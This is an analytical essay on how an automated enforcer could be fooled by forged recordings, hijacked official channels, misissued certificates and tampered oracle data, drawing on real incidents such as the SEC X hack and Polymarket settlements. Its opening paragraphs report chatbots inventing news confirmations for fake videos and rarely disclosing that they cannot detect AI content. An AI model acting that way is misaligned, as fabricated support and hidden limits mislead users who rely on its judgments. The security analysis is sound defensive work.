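The chatbots invented support for some of their wrong answers. ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources confirmed, or were consistent with, a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. Grok attributed one video that still had its logo to "Sora News", which doesn't exist. OpenAI's spokesman acknowledged that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT told users this in only 2.5 per cent of tests. Gemini disclosed the same limitation in 10 per cent and Grok in 13 per cent.

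These figures are not rates of false acceptance, because NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure. An enforcer could respond to a refusal by looking elsewhere. The test also included no genuine videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have got a perfect score. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* presumes that the models were GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, which newer models have since replaced. The results are still a strong argument against relying on a chatbot's judgment of a video without first testing the chatbot.

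Making the fakes took little effort. NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* (2025) reports that Sora 2 produced realistic videos of false claims in 16 of 20 attempts. In a smaller test, Gemini identified all five images from Google's own generator, even without their visible marks. Google hides a watermark in its generator's images, but a forger can choose a generator that adds none.

Chatbots can give better answers about a fake after people have investigated it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial. Most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window was real. Some models corrected errors days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. In those cases the correction seems to have come from human research that the chatbot found online. An enforcer that had to decide on the night of a vote could not count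 on such research being available in time.

### What the error rates mean for an enforcer

Suppose that the enforcer receives 1,000 recordings, each supposedly showing an official act, and only 10 are genuine, the same 1 per cent as for claims of a vote in the invented assembly. A detector that is right 90 per cent of the time on both genuine and fake recordings passes 9 of the genuine ones. It also passes 10 per cent of the 990 fakes, or 99. Only 9 of the 108 recordings that pass, or 8.3 per cent, are genuine.

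The detector is still useful, because a recording that passes is about eight times as likely to be genuine as one chosen at random. But the chance that it is genuine is only 8.3 per cent, which is too low to justify any enforcer changing its rules.

The best commercial video detector in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* was 78 per cent accurate, which gives a worse result. If it were equally accurate on real and fake videos, it would accept about 8 genuine recordings and 218 fakes, so only about 3.5 per cent of the accepted recordings would be genuine.

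A forger can also try more than once. If each fake has a 10 per cent chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). Even if each fake had only a 1 per cent chance, the figure would be about 18 per cent.

Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. Twenty videos from the same generator may all fail because they share a flaw. An enforcer could also treat a run of rejected recordings as a sign of an attack and become stricter. But a forger with a copy of the detector could test thousands of versions in private and submit only one that passes, so the enforcer would see no rejected recordings. Keeping the detector secret would make this harder, though a forger could practise on similar public detectors.

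### Coded light

Detectors can analyze a recording only after it has appeared, when the forger has already chosen what to release. Another approach is to add evidence at the event itself. Cameras that sign their files do this, but they protect only the recordings made with them. Evidence can also be added through the lighting, which every camera in the room records.

*Improvements to time bracketed authentication* proposed an earlier version of this idea, which was to light police interviews with lamps that changed in response to the voices in the room. The video would then contain a trace of the sound, so anyone who replaced the audio would have to alter the lighting to match.

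Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination for Forensic and Photometric Video Analysis*, developed a subtler version at Cornell University. They vary the brightness of a lamp very slightly, in a pattern that looks like random noise. Someone who knows the pattern can use it to recover a picture of the scene as it would look lit by that lamp alone.

A simplified calculation shows how. Let *a* be the light that reaches one pixel from other sources, *b* the light from the coded lamp, and *c(t)* a small variation that averages zero over time. The brightness of the pixel at time *t* is

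*y(t) = a + b(1 + c(t))*

The checker multiplies *y(t)* by *c(t)* and averages the result over many frames. The constant parts average to zero because *c(t)* does, which leaves *b* times the average of *c(t)* squared. The checker knows *c(t)*, so it can divide by that average to get *b*. Repeating this for every pixel produces an image. A face pasted in from elsewhere lacks the right variation and shows up in the image as a dark or distorted patch. Removing part of the speech makes the pattern jump.

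Michael and colleagues argue that the method helps even against a forger who knows about it, because the fake has to look right in ordinary light and also give a plausible picture when someone applies the secret pattern, which the forger doesn't have. TechRadar's *These scientists have a unique way of tackling video deepfakes* reports that the method works under varied lighting and compression, and when the camera moves.

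Schwartz and colleagues, who developed a rival system, object that a trained analyst has to interpret the pictures, so the method doesn't give an automated enforcer a verdict. They also argue that a forger could copy the pattern from a real video onto a fake, because the pattern has no connection with what the speaker says. Michael and colleagues consider a convincing fake of this kind very hard to make. The two positions are partly compatible, since copying the pattern might be easy on a blank wall but difficult on a moving face.

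### Signatures projected beside the speaker

Schwartz and colleagues' system, VeriLight, comes from Columbia University and links the light to the speech. A small unit near the speaker has a camera and a projector, and it works in periods of 4.5 seconds:

1. Software measures the speaker's face and the movements of the lips and expression.
2. It compresses each set of measurements to 150 bits. Unlike an ordinary hash, this kind of summary stays similar for similar inputs, so two cameras at different angles give nearly the same result.
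3. The unit uses a secret key to compute an authentication code for the data, which nobody without the key can forge.
4. During the next period, the projector casts the data and the code onto a nearby surface, such as a wall or podium, as flickering light too faint for people to notice.

To check a video later, software reads the flicker and verifies the code. It then measures the face in the video, counts how many bits differ from the projected record, and marks the video as false if too many differ.

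The researchers tested VeriLight on 20 people reading short passages in front of four cameras, and made over 2,000 deepfakes from the footage. VeriLight detected all of them, with an AUC of at least 0.99 for each of five deepfake generators. Ten conventional detectors scored between 0.34 and 0.96 on the same material. Most of VeriLight's errors were false alarms about genuine videos. The researchers also attacked it with full knowledge of its design by training deepfake models to imitate the expected measurements, but the models either failed or reproduced what the speaker had really done. The researchers do not claim that such an attack is impossible.

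A debating chamber would be more demanding than the test room. The researchers designed the system for still cameras within 3 metres of the speaker and no more than 60 degrees to one side, although zoom extends the range. The camera must have the whole projected area in view, and very bright surroundings can mask the signal. The software could not find the signal in 36 of about 2,400 videos, and all 36 came from one participant's session. A unit at the rostrum would protect only the presiding officer, so members voting from their seats would need their own units.

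Very short edits are a more serious problem. When a forger altered at least 30 per cent of a period (about 1.35 seconds), the AUC was 0.90 or more. It fell to 0.72 for edits covering 10 to 20 per cent, which can be as short as 0.45 seconds, about the time needed to change "ninety" to "a hundred". The forger would have to match the length of the original word exactly, or the rest of the video would no longer match the projected record. The researchers suggest adding a hash of the transcript in future, which would expose a changed number if the speech recognition was accurate.

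VeriLight also doesn't check sound. The weaker attack on a real session, which puts new audio over untouched video, would leave the face and the flicker intact, so the video would pass. An enforcer would need a separate test of whether the speaker's lip movements match the words.

Who controls the key matters even more in the invented assembly. The projected signal carries too little data for an ordinary digital signature, so VeriLight uses the same secret key to create and check its codes. Whoever runs the checking service could therefore produce valid codes for a fake. If the government ran it, the enforcer would gain little protection against the president. The researchers also did not test tampering with the unit itself. They acknowledge that someone could place the unit in front of a screen playing a fake speech, and propose a depth sensor to prevent this.

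## False announcements through genuine official channels

An attacker who can publish through an institution's own website or database doesn't have to forge its documents or fake a recording of its members. The false notice appears among genuine ones, so a reader who checks the official source will find it there.

A gazette notice that 100 members voted to abolish the term limit can be false even if the enforcer reads it over an encrypted connection and the gazette's staff must log in with a password and a one-time code to publish it. Encryption prevents outsiders from altering the notice in transit, and the website's certificate shows which system sent it. The login shows only that somebody entered an employee's password and code.

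If an intruder publishes a false notice through an editor's account, the server will encrypt it like any other notice. If the server signs everything it publishes, it will sign the false notice too.

Intruders have done this to a regulator, a news agency, a court registry and a government's press service.

| Channel | False announcement | Way in | Correction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission's X account, January 2024 | Approval of bitcoin funds | Takeover of a phone number | 15 minutes | Bitcoin rose by over $1,000, then fell by over $2,000 |
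| Polish Press Agency, May 2024 | Partial mobilisation | Intrusion into internal systems | Government denial after 15 minutes | The dispatch reappeared after its first withdrawal |
| Brazil's warrant registry, January 2023 | Arrest of a Supreme Court judge | Stolen credentials and a false judge's account | Discovery the same day | The registry went offline until the next day |
| Qatar News Agency, May 2017 | Remarks by the emir | Malicious file on the website and staff passwords | Prompt denial, but four hours to regain the site | Four states cut ties 12 days later |

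### Bitcoin funds, a day early

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American financial markets. On 9 January 2024, its X account falsely announced that it had approved funds that hold bitcoin and trade on stock exchanges, a decision traders were waiting for. The price of a bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just below $48,000, then fell to around $45,200 after the SEC denied the approval, according to Fortune's *Alabama man pleads guilty to role in SEC social media account hack* (2025).

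The attackers got into the account through the phone company. According to the US Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*, one of them, Eric Council Jr., used a fake identity card to take over the phone number linked to the account, and others then posted the announcement. The SEC (2024) said it had found no evidence that anyone had entered its own systems. It also admitted that X had switched off an extra login check on the account in July 2023, at the request of SEC staff who were having trouble getting in, and that staff turned it on again only after the attack.

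The false post went up at 4:11 pm. At 4:26, staff used the account of the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to warn that it was false, and at 4:42 they posted a correction on the hijacked account. Between the warning and the correction, an enforcer that trusted both accounts could not have told from the accounts alone which one an intruder controlled. A warning within 15 minutes was fast by human standards, but software that acts immediately on what it reads, as some automatic contracts do, would have acted long before then.

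The SEC makes its decisions public first on its website and then in the Federal Register, the US government's gazette, not on social media. An enforcer that knew this would have checked the website and found no approval. It should likewise accept an amendment only from the channel that the law designates as the record, and treat an announcement anywhere else as a reason to check that channel.

A plausibility check would not have caught the false announcement, because the SEC did approve the funds the next day. An enforcer that accepted the post would have been wrong for a day and might never have detected the error. In the invented assembly, an attacker could announce an amendment the day before the vote, when everyone expected it to pass, and the members could still vote it down.

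### A mobilisation nobody ordered

At 2 pm on 31 May 2024, the state-owned Polish Press Agency (PAP) published a dispatch about a partial mobilisation. According to the translation in Notes from Poland (2024), Poland would call up 200,000 former soldiers and civilians and send them all to Ukraine. PAP withdrew the dispatch, but it reappeared at 2:20 pm and PAP withdrew it again. PAP (2024) said that its staff had neither written nor sent either version.

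The first dispatch stayed up for two minutes according to TVP World's *Poland's press agency targeted by hackers, all points to Russia*, but eight according to Value The Markets' *Poland says a fake news report on mobilizing 200,000 men*. Fifteen minutes after the story first appeared, the prime minister's chief of staff denied it on X.

The second dispatch suggests that the intruder still had access after the first withdrawal. An enforcer that treated the withdrawal as the end of the attack might have accepted the repeat as a new, confirmed version. After one false entry, an enforcer should distrust the whole channel until the institution has found and closed the intruder's way in.

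PAP's deputy editor said the agency had identified and secured the route used in the attack. Public accounts give few details about the route, though Polskie Radio's *Poland to probe cyberattack on its news agency* reports that hackers had infiltrated internal systems. Ministers blamed Russia the same day. PAP's *Prosecutors open investigation* (2024) reports that prosecutors began an inquiry into people working in or for foreign intelligence and assigned it to the Internal Security Agency.

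The dispatch attributed the mobilisation to Prime Minister Donald Tusk, but under Poland's constitution the president orders a mobilisation at the prime minister's request. An enforcer that knew the procedure would have looked for a presidential order and found none. A plausibility check based on recent news would have been less useful, because Poland's foreign minister had said that same week that the government should not rule out sending troops to Ukraine.

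### A judge's warrant for his own arrest

The SEC's X account and PAP's website only reported acts that other records could confirm or refute. In Brazil, an intruder altered the official record itself. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, runs a national registry of arrest warrants and release orders. On 4 January 2023, a warrant ostensibly signed by Alexandre de Moraes appeared there, ordering his own arrest. Moraes was a Supreme Court judge who also headed the electoral court.

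The wording was absurd. ABCD Jornal's *Retirado do ar, sistema que monitora prisões será restabelecido nesta quinta-feira* quotes passages in which Moraes compares himself to a god of Olympus, orders his own exemplary punishment and ends with a slogan of President Lula's supporters. A person would have seen the joke at once, but a program that checked only the names, the type of order and the issuing account might have found nothing wrong.

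The investigators' account appears in *Petição 11.626 Distrito Federal* (2023), a decision of Brazil's Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal) that Moraes wrote himself. The intruder used a contractor's credentials to enter the system that manages access rights. There he created a false user account with a judge's privileges, and the warrant was issued from that account the same day. The registry's software accepted the warrant because judges' accounts are authorized to issue them.

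Technicians at the Council found the false user by restoring a backup from 3 January and comparing its list of users with the current one. An enforcer could similarly keep dated copies of the list of people entitled to publish in the gazette, and hold back any amendment from an account created a few hours earlier. This would not catch an intruder who used an established editor's account.

Ten false orders to release prisoners also entered the registry. The police said that whoever entered them had misused judges' electronic signatures, and that circumstances outside the intruder's control kept prisons from carrying them out. These orders were probably more dangerous than the warrant, because a routine release attracts much less attention than the arrest of a Supreme Court judge. The hacker, Walter Delgatti Neto, confessed to the warrant but denied issuing the release orders. He said he had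 shared a password with an acquaintance.

The Council discovered the misuse on the day it happened, blocked the credential and took the registry offline. It expected to restore the system by 1 pm the next day. Delgatti told police in June that he had kept other access after the shutdown and could still enter some of the Council's systems, a claim the police said they could not rule out.

### The convictions and a second attack

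In May 2025, a Supreme Court panel sentenced Delgatti to eight years and three months in prison and Carla Zambelli, a member of Congress, to ten years, according to MercoPress' *Brazil* (2025). Prosecutors said Zambelli had directed the attack, while her lawyers said there was no evidence against her.

The panel convicted both of them of two crimes, breaking into a computer system and *falsidade ideológica*, which covers false content in a document whose form may be genuine. The defence argued that one crime absorbed the other. Cármen Lúcia, a member of the panel, rejected this in her vote, *Ação Penal 2.428 Distrito Federal*, because the two laws protect separate interests. An enforcer needs the same distinction, because securing the registry's computers protects against the first crime, but an authorised official can commit the second without breaking into anything.

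The attackers seem to have wanted people to notice the false warrant. According to The Brazilian Report's *Details on the hacking charges against Congresswoman Carla Zambelli*, prosecutors argued that Zambelli was trying to discredit electronic voting by embarrassing the courts over their computer system. An obvious fake in the gazette could discredit a genuine amendment, just as a clumsy forged document could.

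Moraes oversaw the investigation and sat on the panel. On 22 May 2026, Italy's highest court refused to extradite Zambelli, finding that his role as both judge and victim cast doubt on the panel's impartiality. Edson Fachin, president of Brazil's Supreme Court, replied that the trial had followed due process and that the panel had considered and rejected the objections to Moraes, according to Correio Braziliense's *STF reage à ofensiva italiana contra Moraes* (2026). The Italian court's reported objection was to the judge, and the hacker had confessed to the forgery. In other cases the evidence may be less clear, and an enforcer would have to rely on a breached institution's account of which entries were false.

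In a separate dispute, the Chamber of Deputies voted in December 2025 to let Zambelli keep her seat in Congress. Two days later, the Supreme Court panel upheld an order by Moraes that removed her immediately, as Correio Braziliense's *STF mantém cassação de Zambelli* (2025) reported. Genuine feeds from the two institutions could have conflicted on whether she was a member. The enforcer would need a legal rule about which institution decides, because better security would not resolve such a conflict.

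More false warrants later appeared in the registry. In February 2026, police in the state of Goiás searched homes while investigating the theft of court staff's passwords. Mac Cord (2026) reports in *Polícia mira hacker do DF em fraude no TJ-GO* that someone had used a single credential to insert, change or delete warrants 102 times, and on 20 January had entered the identity numbers of Lula and Moraes. Police said a 15-year-old had confessed. They believed sellers offered the credentials through messaging platforms, partly so that gang members could have their warrants lifted. The authorities said they had corrected the entries before any criminal benefited.

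The Council and the police stressed that the intruder had logged in with valid passwords and had not breached the system itself. That distinction matters to the engineers who maintain the registry, but the false entries would have looked the same to an enforcer either way.

### Remarks by the emir of Qatar

On 24 May 2017, the website of the Qatar News Agency published false statements in the name of the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al-Thani. *An Official Source at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017) puts the attack at 12:14 am and says the agency took four hours to regain control of the site. The statements also appeared on the agency's Twitter feed. The government announced at once that hackers had posted them, according to *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (Qatar's Government Communications Office, 2018).

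The intruders had prepared for weeks. Investigators found that they had exploited a flaw in the website and planted a file in April, according to *Ministry of the Interior Statement on Piracy Crime on Qatar News Agency* (2017), published by Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Gulf Times' *Cyberattack process started as early as April 19* adds that they obtained the passwords of all the agency's employees on 28 April. An enforcer watching the site between the break-in and the false announcement would have seen normal, accurate news, so several weeks of accurate news is weak evidence that a channel is secure.

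On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar, partly because of the comments, according to *Qatar investigation finds state news agency hacked* (2017), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Qatar's government calls the comments a pretext. If Qatar is right, better verification would not have prevented the break, because the four states were looking for a reason to act.

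Nobody has settled who was responsible for the Qatar hack. IBTimes UK's *Who was behind the Qatar hack?* reports that American intelligence officials suspected the United Arab Emirates but did not know whether its government had carried out the attack or hired others. A documentary by Qatar-based Al Jazeera blamed a group in a Saudi ministry, according to The New Arab's *Saudi-based agents hacked Qatar state news website, documentary reveals*.

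The denial came quickly, but an enforcer could not treat it as conclusive because, like the Kremlin's denial of the Putin address, it came from the government whose ruler had supposedly spoken. Technical evidence such as the planted file supports a denial better, if someone outside the government can examine it. The government announced its investigators' main findings two weeks after the attack and two days after the four states had acted.

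### Website certificates for the wrong party

The intruders in these cases got into an official account or system. An attacker might instead imitate the gazette's website and divert the enforcer's connection to the copy. The gazette's certificate should prevent this, since an impostor can't normally get one in the gazette's name, but the companies and non-profit organisations that issue certificates can misidentify an applicant.

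An issuer usually checks only that the applicant controls the website's address. It might ask the applicant to place a random code on the site, then visit the site to see whether the code is there. The check therefore depends on the issuer's request reaching the right computer.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. Networks still accept many of these announcements without checking them. If a network falsely announces that it can reach the gazette's server, some neighbouring networks will send it traffic meant for that server. If this includes the issuer's traffic, the attacker's computer answers the request with the code and passes the check. The issuer then gives the attacker a valid certificate for the gazette's website.

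In 2018, Henry Birge-Lee and colleagues at Princeton University used their own websites as targets to show that this worked against five leading issuers. In February 2022, criminals used the method against users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, and stole about $1.9 million.

False announcements often reach only part of the internet, so an issuer can reduce the risk by repeating the check from distant places. The CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers set certificate rules, made this compulsory in March 2025. Issuers first had to use at least two remote locations in addition to their main one. Since September 2025, they have had to refuse a certificate if too few of the remote checks agree. With two to five remote locations, only one may disagree. The minimum rose to four remote locations in June 2026 and will rise to five in December.

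A simple calculation shows the benefit. Suppose that a false announcement diverts traffic from any given location with probability *p*, independently of the others. With only the main check, the attacker succeeds with probability *p*. With four remote checks, the attacker must also divert at least three of them, so the probability becomes

*p × (4p³(1 − p) + p⁴)*

If *p* is 20 per cent, the chance of success falls from 20 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If *p* is 50 per cent, it falls only from 50 per cent to about 16 per cent. Real locations are not independent, because their traffic may pass through the same large networks, and some false announcements spread almost everywhere. An attacker who diverts traffic close to the gazette's own server can also fool every location at once.

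The enforcer could protect itself further by obtaining the gazette's public key before any dispute and treating an unexpected new key as a warning. It could also fetch the gazette from several networks and compare the copies. These measures would not protect it against the government that owns the gazette, because that government controls the website's address and is therefore entitled to the certificate.

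### Proving what a website served

A government could also publish a genuine notice and then delete it. Suppose the assembly strips the presidency of its emergency powers, the gazette reports the vote, and the notice disappears an hour later. A member who saw the page could send the enforcer a screenshot, but anyone can fake a screenshot.

A saved copy of the encrypted connection is not much better. At the start of a connection, the website uses its certificate to identify itself. After that, the site and the visitor protect the page with secret keys they both hold, so the visitor can invent a page and encrypt it just as the site would have done.

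TLSNotary, an open-source project named after TLS, the standard encryption for websites, closes this gap by involving a verifier during the connection:

1. The visitor and the verifier each hold part of the secret keys, so neither can forge a page alone.
2. They carry out the encryption together through a joint calculation, in which the verifier doesn't see the page.
3. The visitor commits to the encrypted reply from the website, and only then receives the verifier's part of the keys.
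4. The visitor reveals all or part of the page and proves that it matches the reply.

The website's operator doesn't have to cooperate or know about any of this. DECO, a system from Cornell University researchers, works similarly. Town Crier, an earlier Cornell system, fetches the page inside a protected area of a processor, so its users have to trust the chip and its maker.

A dishonest verifier could help the visitor forge a proof in TLSNotary, so the enforcer should act as the verifier or choose one that neither side in the dispute controls. The verifier must also take part while the page is still online, because the method cannot prove what a website served in the past.

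Even a perfect proof shows only what the website sent. Somebody who used TLSNotary on PAP's website at one minute past two on 31 May 2024 could have obtained a valid proof that PAP had reported a mobilisation, although nobody had ordered one. If an attacker had diverted internet traffic to obtain a certificate for the gazette's website, the proof would name the gazette but contain the attacker's text. Some pages also display words that visitors typed, such as comments or search terms. The proof therefore has to cover the page's exact address and enough of the page to show who wrote the relevant words.

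These systems would be most useful against a government that denied publishing something. A valid proof would show that the notice of the vote had been on the gazette's website, and the enforcer could then ask why it had disappeared. The government could answer, as Qatar did, that hackers had put it there.

### When the government runs the feed

In all four cases, the institution or its government said the announcement was false. But a president who controls the gazette can order its staff to publish an invented amendment from their own accounts, and order its press office to confirm it. Methods for detecting intruders would not reveal this, because no one would have broken in.

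Control of official media can change quickly. Tusk's government took over Poland's state media, including PAP, shortly after it came to power in December 2023. After the false dispatches, the leader of the opposition Law and Justice party called the takeover illegal and said it had damaged the state's information institutions. Nothing suggests that the government was involved in the dispatches. But an enforcer that trusted PAP under one government would have had to decide whether to keep trusting it under the next.

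In January 2026, news organisations reported that the White House had posted an altered photograph of a woman's arrest in Minnesota. She appeared to be sobbing in the White House's version, but her face was calm in the one the homeland security secretary had posted earlier. When reporters asked about the difference, the White House pointed them to a post in which one of its officials wrote that "the memes will continue."

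The arrest was real and the picture had no legal effect, so this is a minor example. But the account was genuine, nobody had hacked it, and the White House did not retract the picture. People could detect the change because another official had already published a different version. If the government had altered the photograph before anyone posted it, people would have needed a picture from someone outside the government to detect the change.

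An incumbent can also mislead an enforcer by not publishing a decision. In March 2016, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down changes to the law that governed it. The Law and Justice government said the ruling was invalid and refused to print it in the official journal, where it did not appear until 2018. Under Poland's constitution, the Tribunal's rulings take effect when they are published. An enforcer that relied on the journal would have kept applying the struck-down changes for two years, although the Tribunal had publicly announced its decision.

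In the invented assembly, a president who had lost the emergency powers could use the same method to keep them. To prevent this, the constitution could let the assembly publish its own amendments through a system that the government doesn't run. The presiding officer's staff could then invent or suppress a vote, but the president would need their help, and members who disagreed could publish their own record of how they had voted.

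## What happened when contracts settled automatically on tampered data

People who saw the false announcements from the SEC and the Polish Press Agency could wait for a denial before they acted. An automatic contract pays out on the evidence available when the objection period ends, so a later denial may not stop the payment. An automated enforcer would have the same problem, because it too would have to turn a report of an event into a binding result.

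The most useful failures to study come from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events by buying tokens for a particular outcome. Each token pays $1 if its outcome wins and nothing otherwise. For most questions, the winner is chosen by an oracle from UMA (Universal Market Access), a blockchain protocol, rather than by Polymarket's staff.

### How a market decides what happened

UMA runs an optimistic oracle, which accepts a claimed outcome as true unless somebody objects in time. Polymarket's documentation describes the procedure:

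1. Before betting starts, the market's rules define the event, the deadline and the source that will settle the question, such as an official announcement or a particular website.
2. When the outcome seems clear, a proposer submits it with a bond, usually $750. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the bond. Otherwise the proposer gets it back with a small reward.
3. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market accepts the outcome and winners can collect.
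4. A first dispute starts a new round with a second proposal.
5. If somebody disputes that proposal as well, holders of UMA's own tokens decide. They debate the evidence for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours.

An undisputed market therefore settles about two hours after the proposal, and one that goes to a vote takes four to six days. Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*, a page by the site's users, adds that nobody can challenge a proposal once the oracle has accepted it.

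*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5 per cent of proposals to UMA's oracle are disputed, and suggests adding language models between automatic acceptance and a human vote. The dispute rate doesn't measure how often the oracle is wrong, because it accepts false outcomes that nobody disputes.

A dispute may not help if the source itself is wrong. When the rules name a website, a voter who follows them has to go by what the website showed, and may have to confirm an outcome that never happened.

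Some of Polymarket's bets on short-term price movements settle without the dispute process, using average prices from Chainlink, another oracle. The same prices always give the same result, which prevents arguments about the rules, but a bettor has no chance to argue that the prices are false.

### An edit to a war map

In November 2025, Polymarket users could bet on whether Russian forces would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by mid-month. The market relied on an interactive map from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, users had put $1.3 million into the market, and a few stood to profit by up to 33,000 per cent.

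Shortly before the market settled, the map changed to show Russian troops in control of a key intersection, although nothing else indicated such an advance. Polymarket paid the people who had bet on a Russian capture. By the next morning the change had disappeared from the map, and Ukrainian forces were still fighting for the town.

In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute called the edit unauthorised and apologised. It said the edit was made on the night of 15 to 16 November, US Eastern time, and that the false advance was gone before the next day's normal work began. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* gives an earlier time, just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November (early morning in Washington). On either account, a two-hour challenge period could have ended well before the institute corrected the map.

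The institute has confirmed the unauthorised edit but not who made it or why. On 18 November it removed a researcher's name from its website and from the credits of its maps. One unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him, but the institute did not confirm this. The removal does not prove that he made the edit. Whoever made it may have had a bet or taken a bribe, but the timing of the edit does not prove either.

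Some bettors also suspect an earlier change, made on 29 October just before another market settled, which showed Russian troops holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk. Two rival maps showed no such advance. This is weaker evidence of tampering, because front lines are hard to establish, so honest mapmakers can disagree about them.

The institute had never agreed to let its maps be used to settle bets, and it told 404 Media that it strongly objected. Its staff revise the map throughout the day, and every revision is subject to review, so anyone who treated the map as a live record was relying on a draft. Since the incident, the institute has put one note on the map while staff are editing it and another when the day's changes are final. It asks readers to treat the map as its settled assessment only when the second note appears.

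An enforcer could likewise ignore a gazette notice until the gazette marks it as final. That would screen out drafts and many honest mistakes. It would help less against an insider, since someone who can edit the notice may also be able to mark it final. The mark would give more protection if it required a second official's signing key.

### Two warm evenings in Paris

Somebody altered a published record at Myrnohrad, but in the next case somebody may have interfered with the measurement before it was recorded.

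Polymarket's bets on the daily high temperature in Paris used a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, its readings jumped by 4 and 5 degrees Celsius, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On the second evening, the air had cooled from an afternoon high of 18.8 degrees when the reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees in 12 minutes. The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* notes that each spike set the day's high, so a few minutes of false readings were enough to change the result.

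One user won nearly $14,000 on a $735 bet on the first day, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. On the second day, another user made a $21,398 profit from $119 and later deleted their account, NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual.

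If somebody did heat the sensor, every later step in the evidence chain could still have worked. The station would have measured the air around it correctly and sent that reading, and a digital signature on it would have been valid. Comparison with other instruments exposed the problem. Bubblemaps, a company that analyses blockchain data, found that no other station in the area had recorded the second jump.

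Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, had set up alerts for extreme swings and received one after the first spike. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, noticed it too. But one of their early theories was that someone had made an innocent mistake, and the second spike came nine days later. Such alerts protect an automatic contract only if settlement pauses while somebody investigates.

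Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it was relying on "physical findings" about one of its instruments as well as the sensor data. According to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from France's gambling regulator, the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to the national cybercrime office. In mid-July the regulator was still saying only that the sensors "may have been hacked".

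Weather enthusiasts suggested that somebody had used a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported that nobody had confirmed the cause. Hallali thinks a portable heat source would have been enough, but that shows only that the theory is possible. The winning bets are suspicious because of their timing, like the Myrnohrad edit, but they do not identify anyone who touched the station. The regulator also complained that Polymarket did not verify its users' identities, which would make it harder to connect a bettor with a visitor to the airport.

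On 19 April, Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a station at another airport, Le Bourget. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that the company made no public announcement and did not reverse the payouts. Critics objected that the market still depended on a single data provider. The switch also did not make tampering any harder. A rule that compared readings from both airports and suspended payment if they differed by an unusual amount would at least have forced an attacker to tamper with two stations at once.

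### Missing rain in Colorado

Two stations might not have been enough either, as an older American fraud shows. The US government funds crop insurance that pays farmers when less rain falls than usual. Between July 2016 and June 2017, a group in Colorado covered or damaged rain gauges to make them record too little rain. Some of the gauges belonged to the federal weather agency.

Two farmers, Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, pleaded guilty. Esch received two months in prison and Jagers six, and the court ordered them to pay $3.1 million in restitution, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado). They also agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle civil claims, without admitting anything beyond their guilty pleas.

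Super Punch's *Ranchers convicted of tampering with rain gauges to defraud the federal government* (2024) quotes a CBS report that the group allegedly tampered with gauges in eight towns in Colorado and Kansas. If so, a program that compared some of those gauges with one another could have found that their readings matched, because the same group had driven from place to place to alter them all. Newser's *Ranchers Fake a Drought, End Up Behind Bars* (2024) reports that weather experts were puzzled because gauges kept recording almost no rain on days with storms, which the group could not hide.

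The invented assembly could have the same weakness if one contractor maintained the equipment that carried the roll call, the gazette and the broadcaster's captions.

The courts recovered money from the farmers, but prosecutors announced the sentences more than six years after the tampering ended. An enforcer that wrongly accepted an amendment would need a remedy much sooner.

### Voters with something to gain

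In March 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April. The result was disputed, though no false document or faulty sensor was involved. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reports that the market's implied chance of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 per cent between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had reached no official agreement. UMA's token holders voted to resolve the bet as "yes".

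*Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* reports that a holder with about 1.3 million tokens, one of the five largest stakes in UMA's voting system, had voted "yes". Polymarket acknowledged that the market had settled too soon but refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure". Many users suspected that the large holder had manipulated the vote. The article found no participant who seemed to have made a large profit, so the case for deliberate fraud is incomplete. But token holders can also place bets, and may then have a financial interest in the result of the vote.

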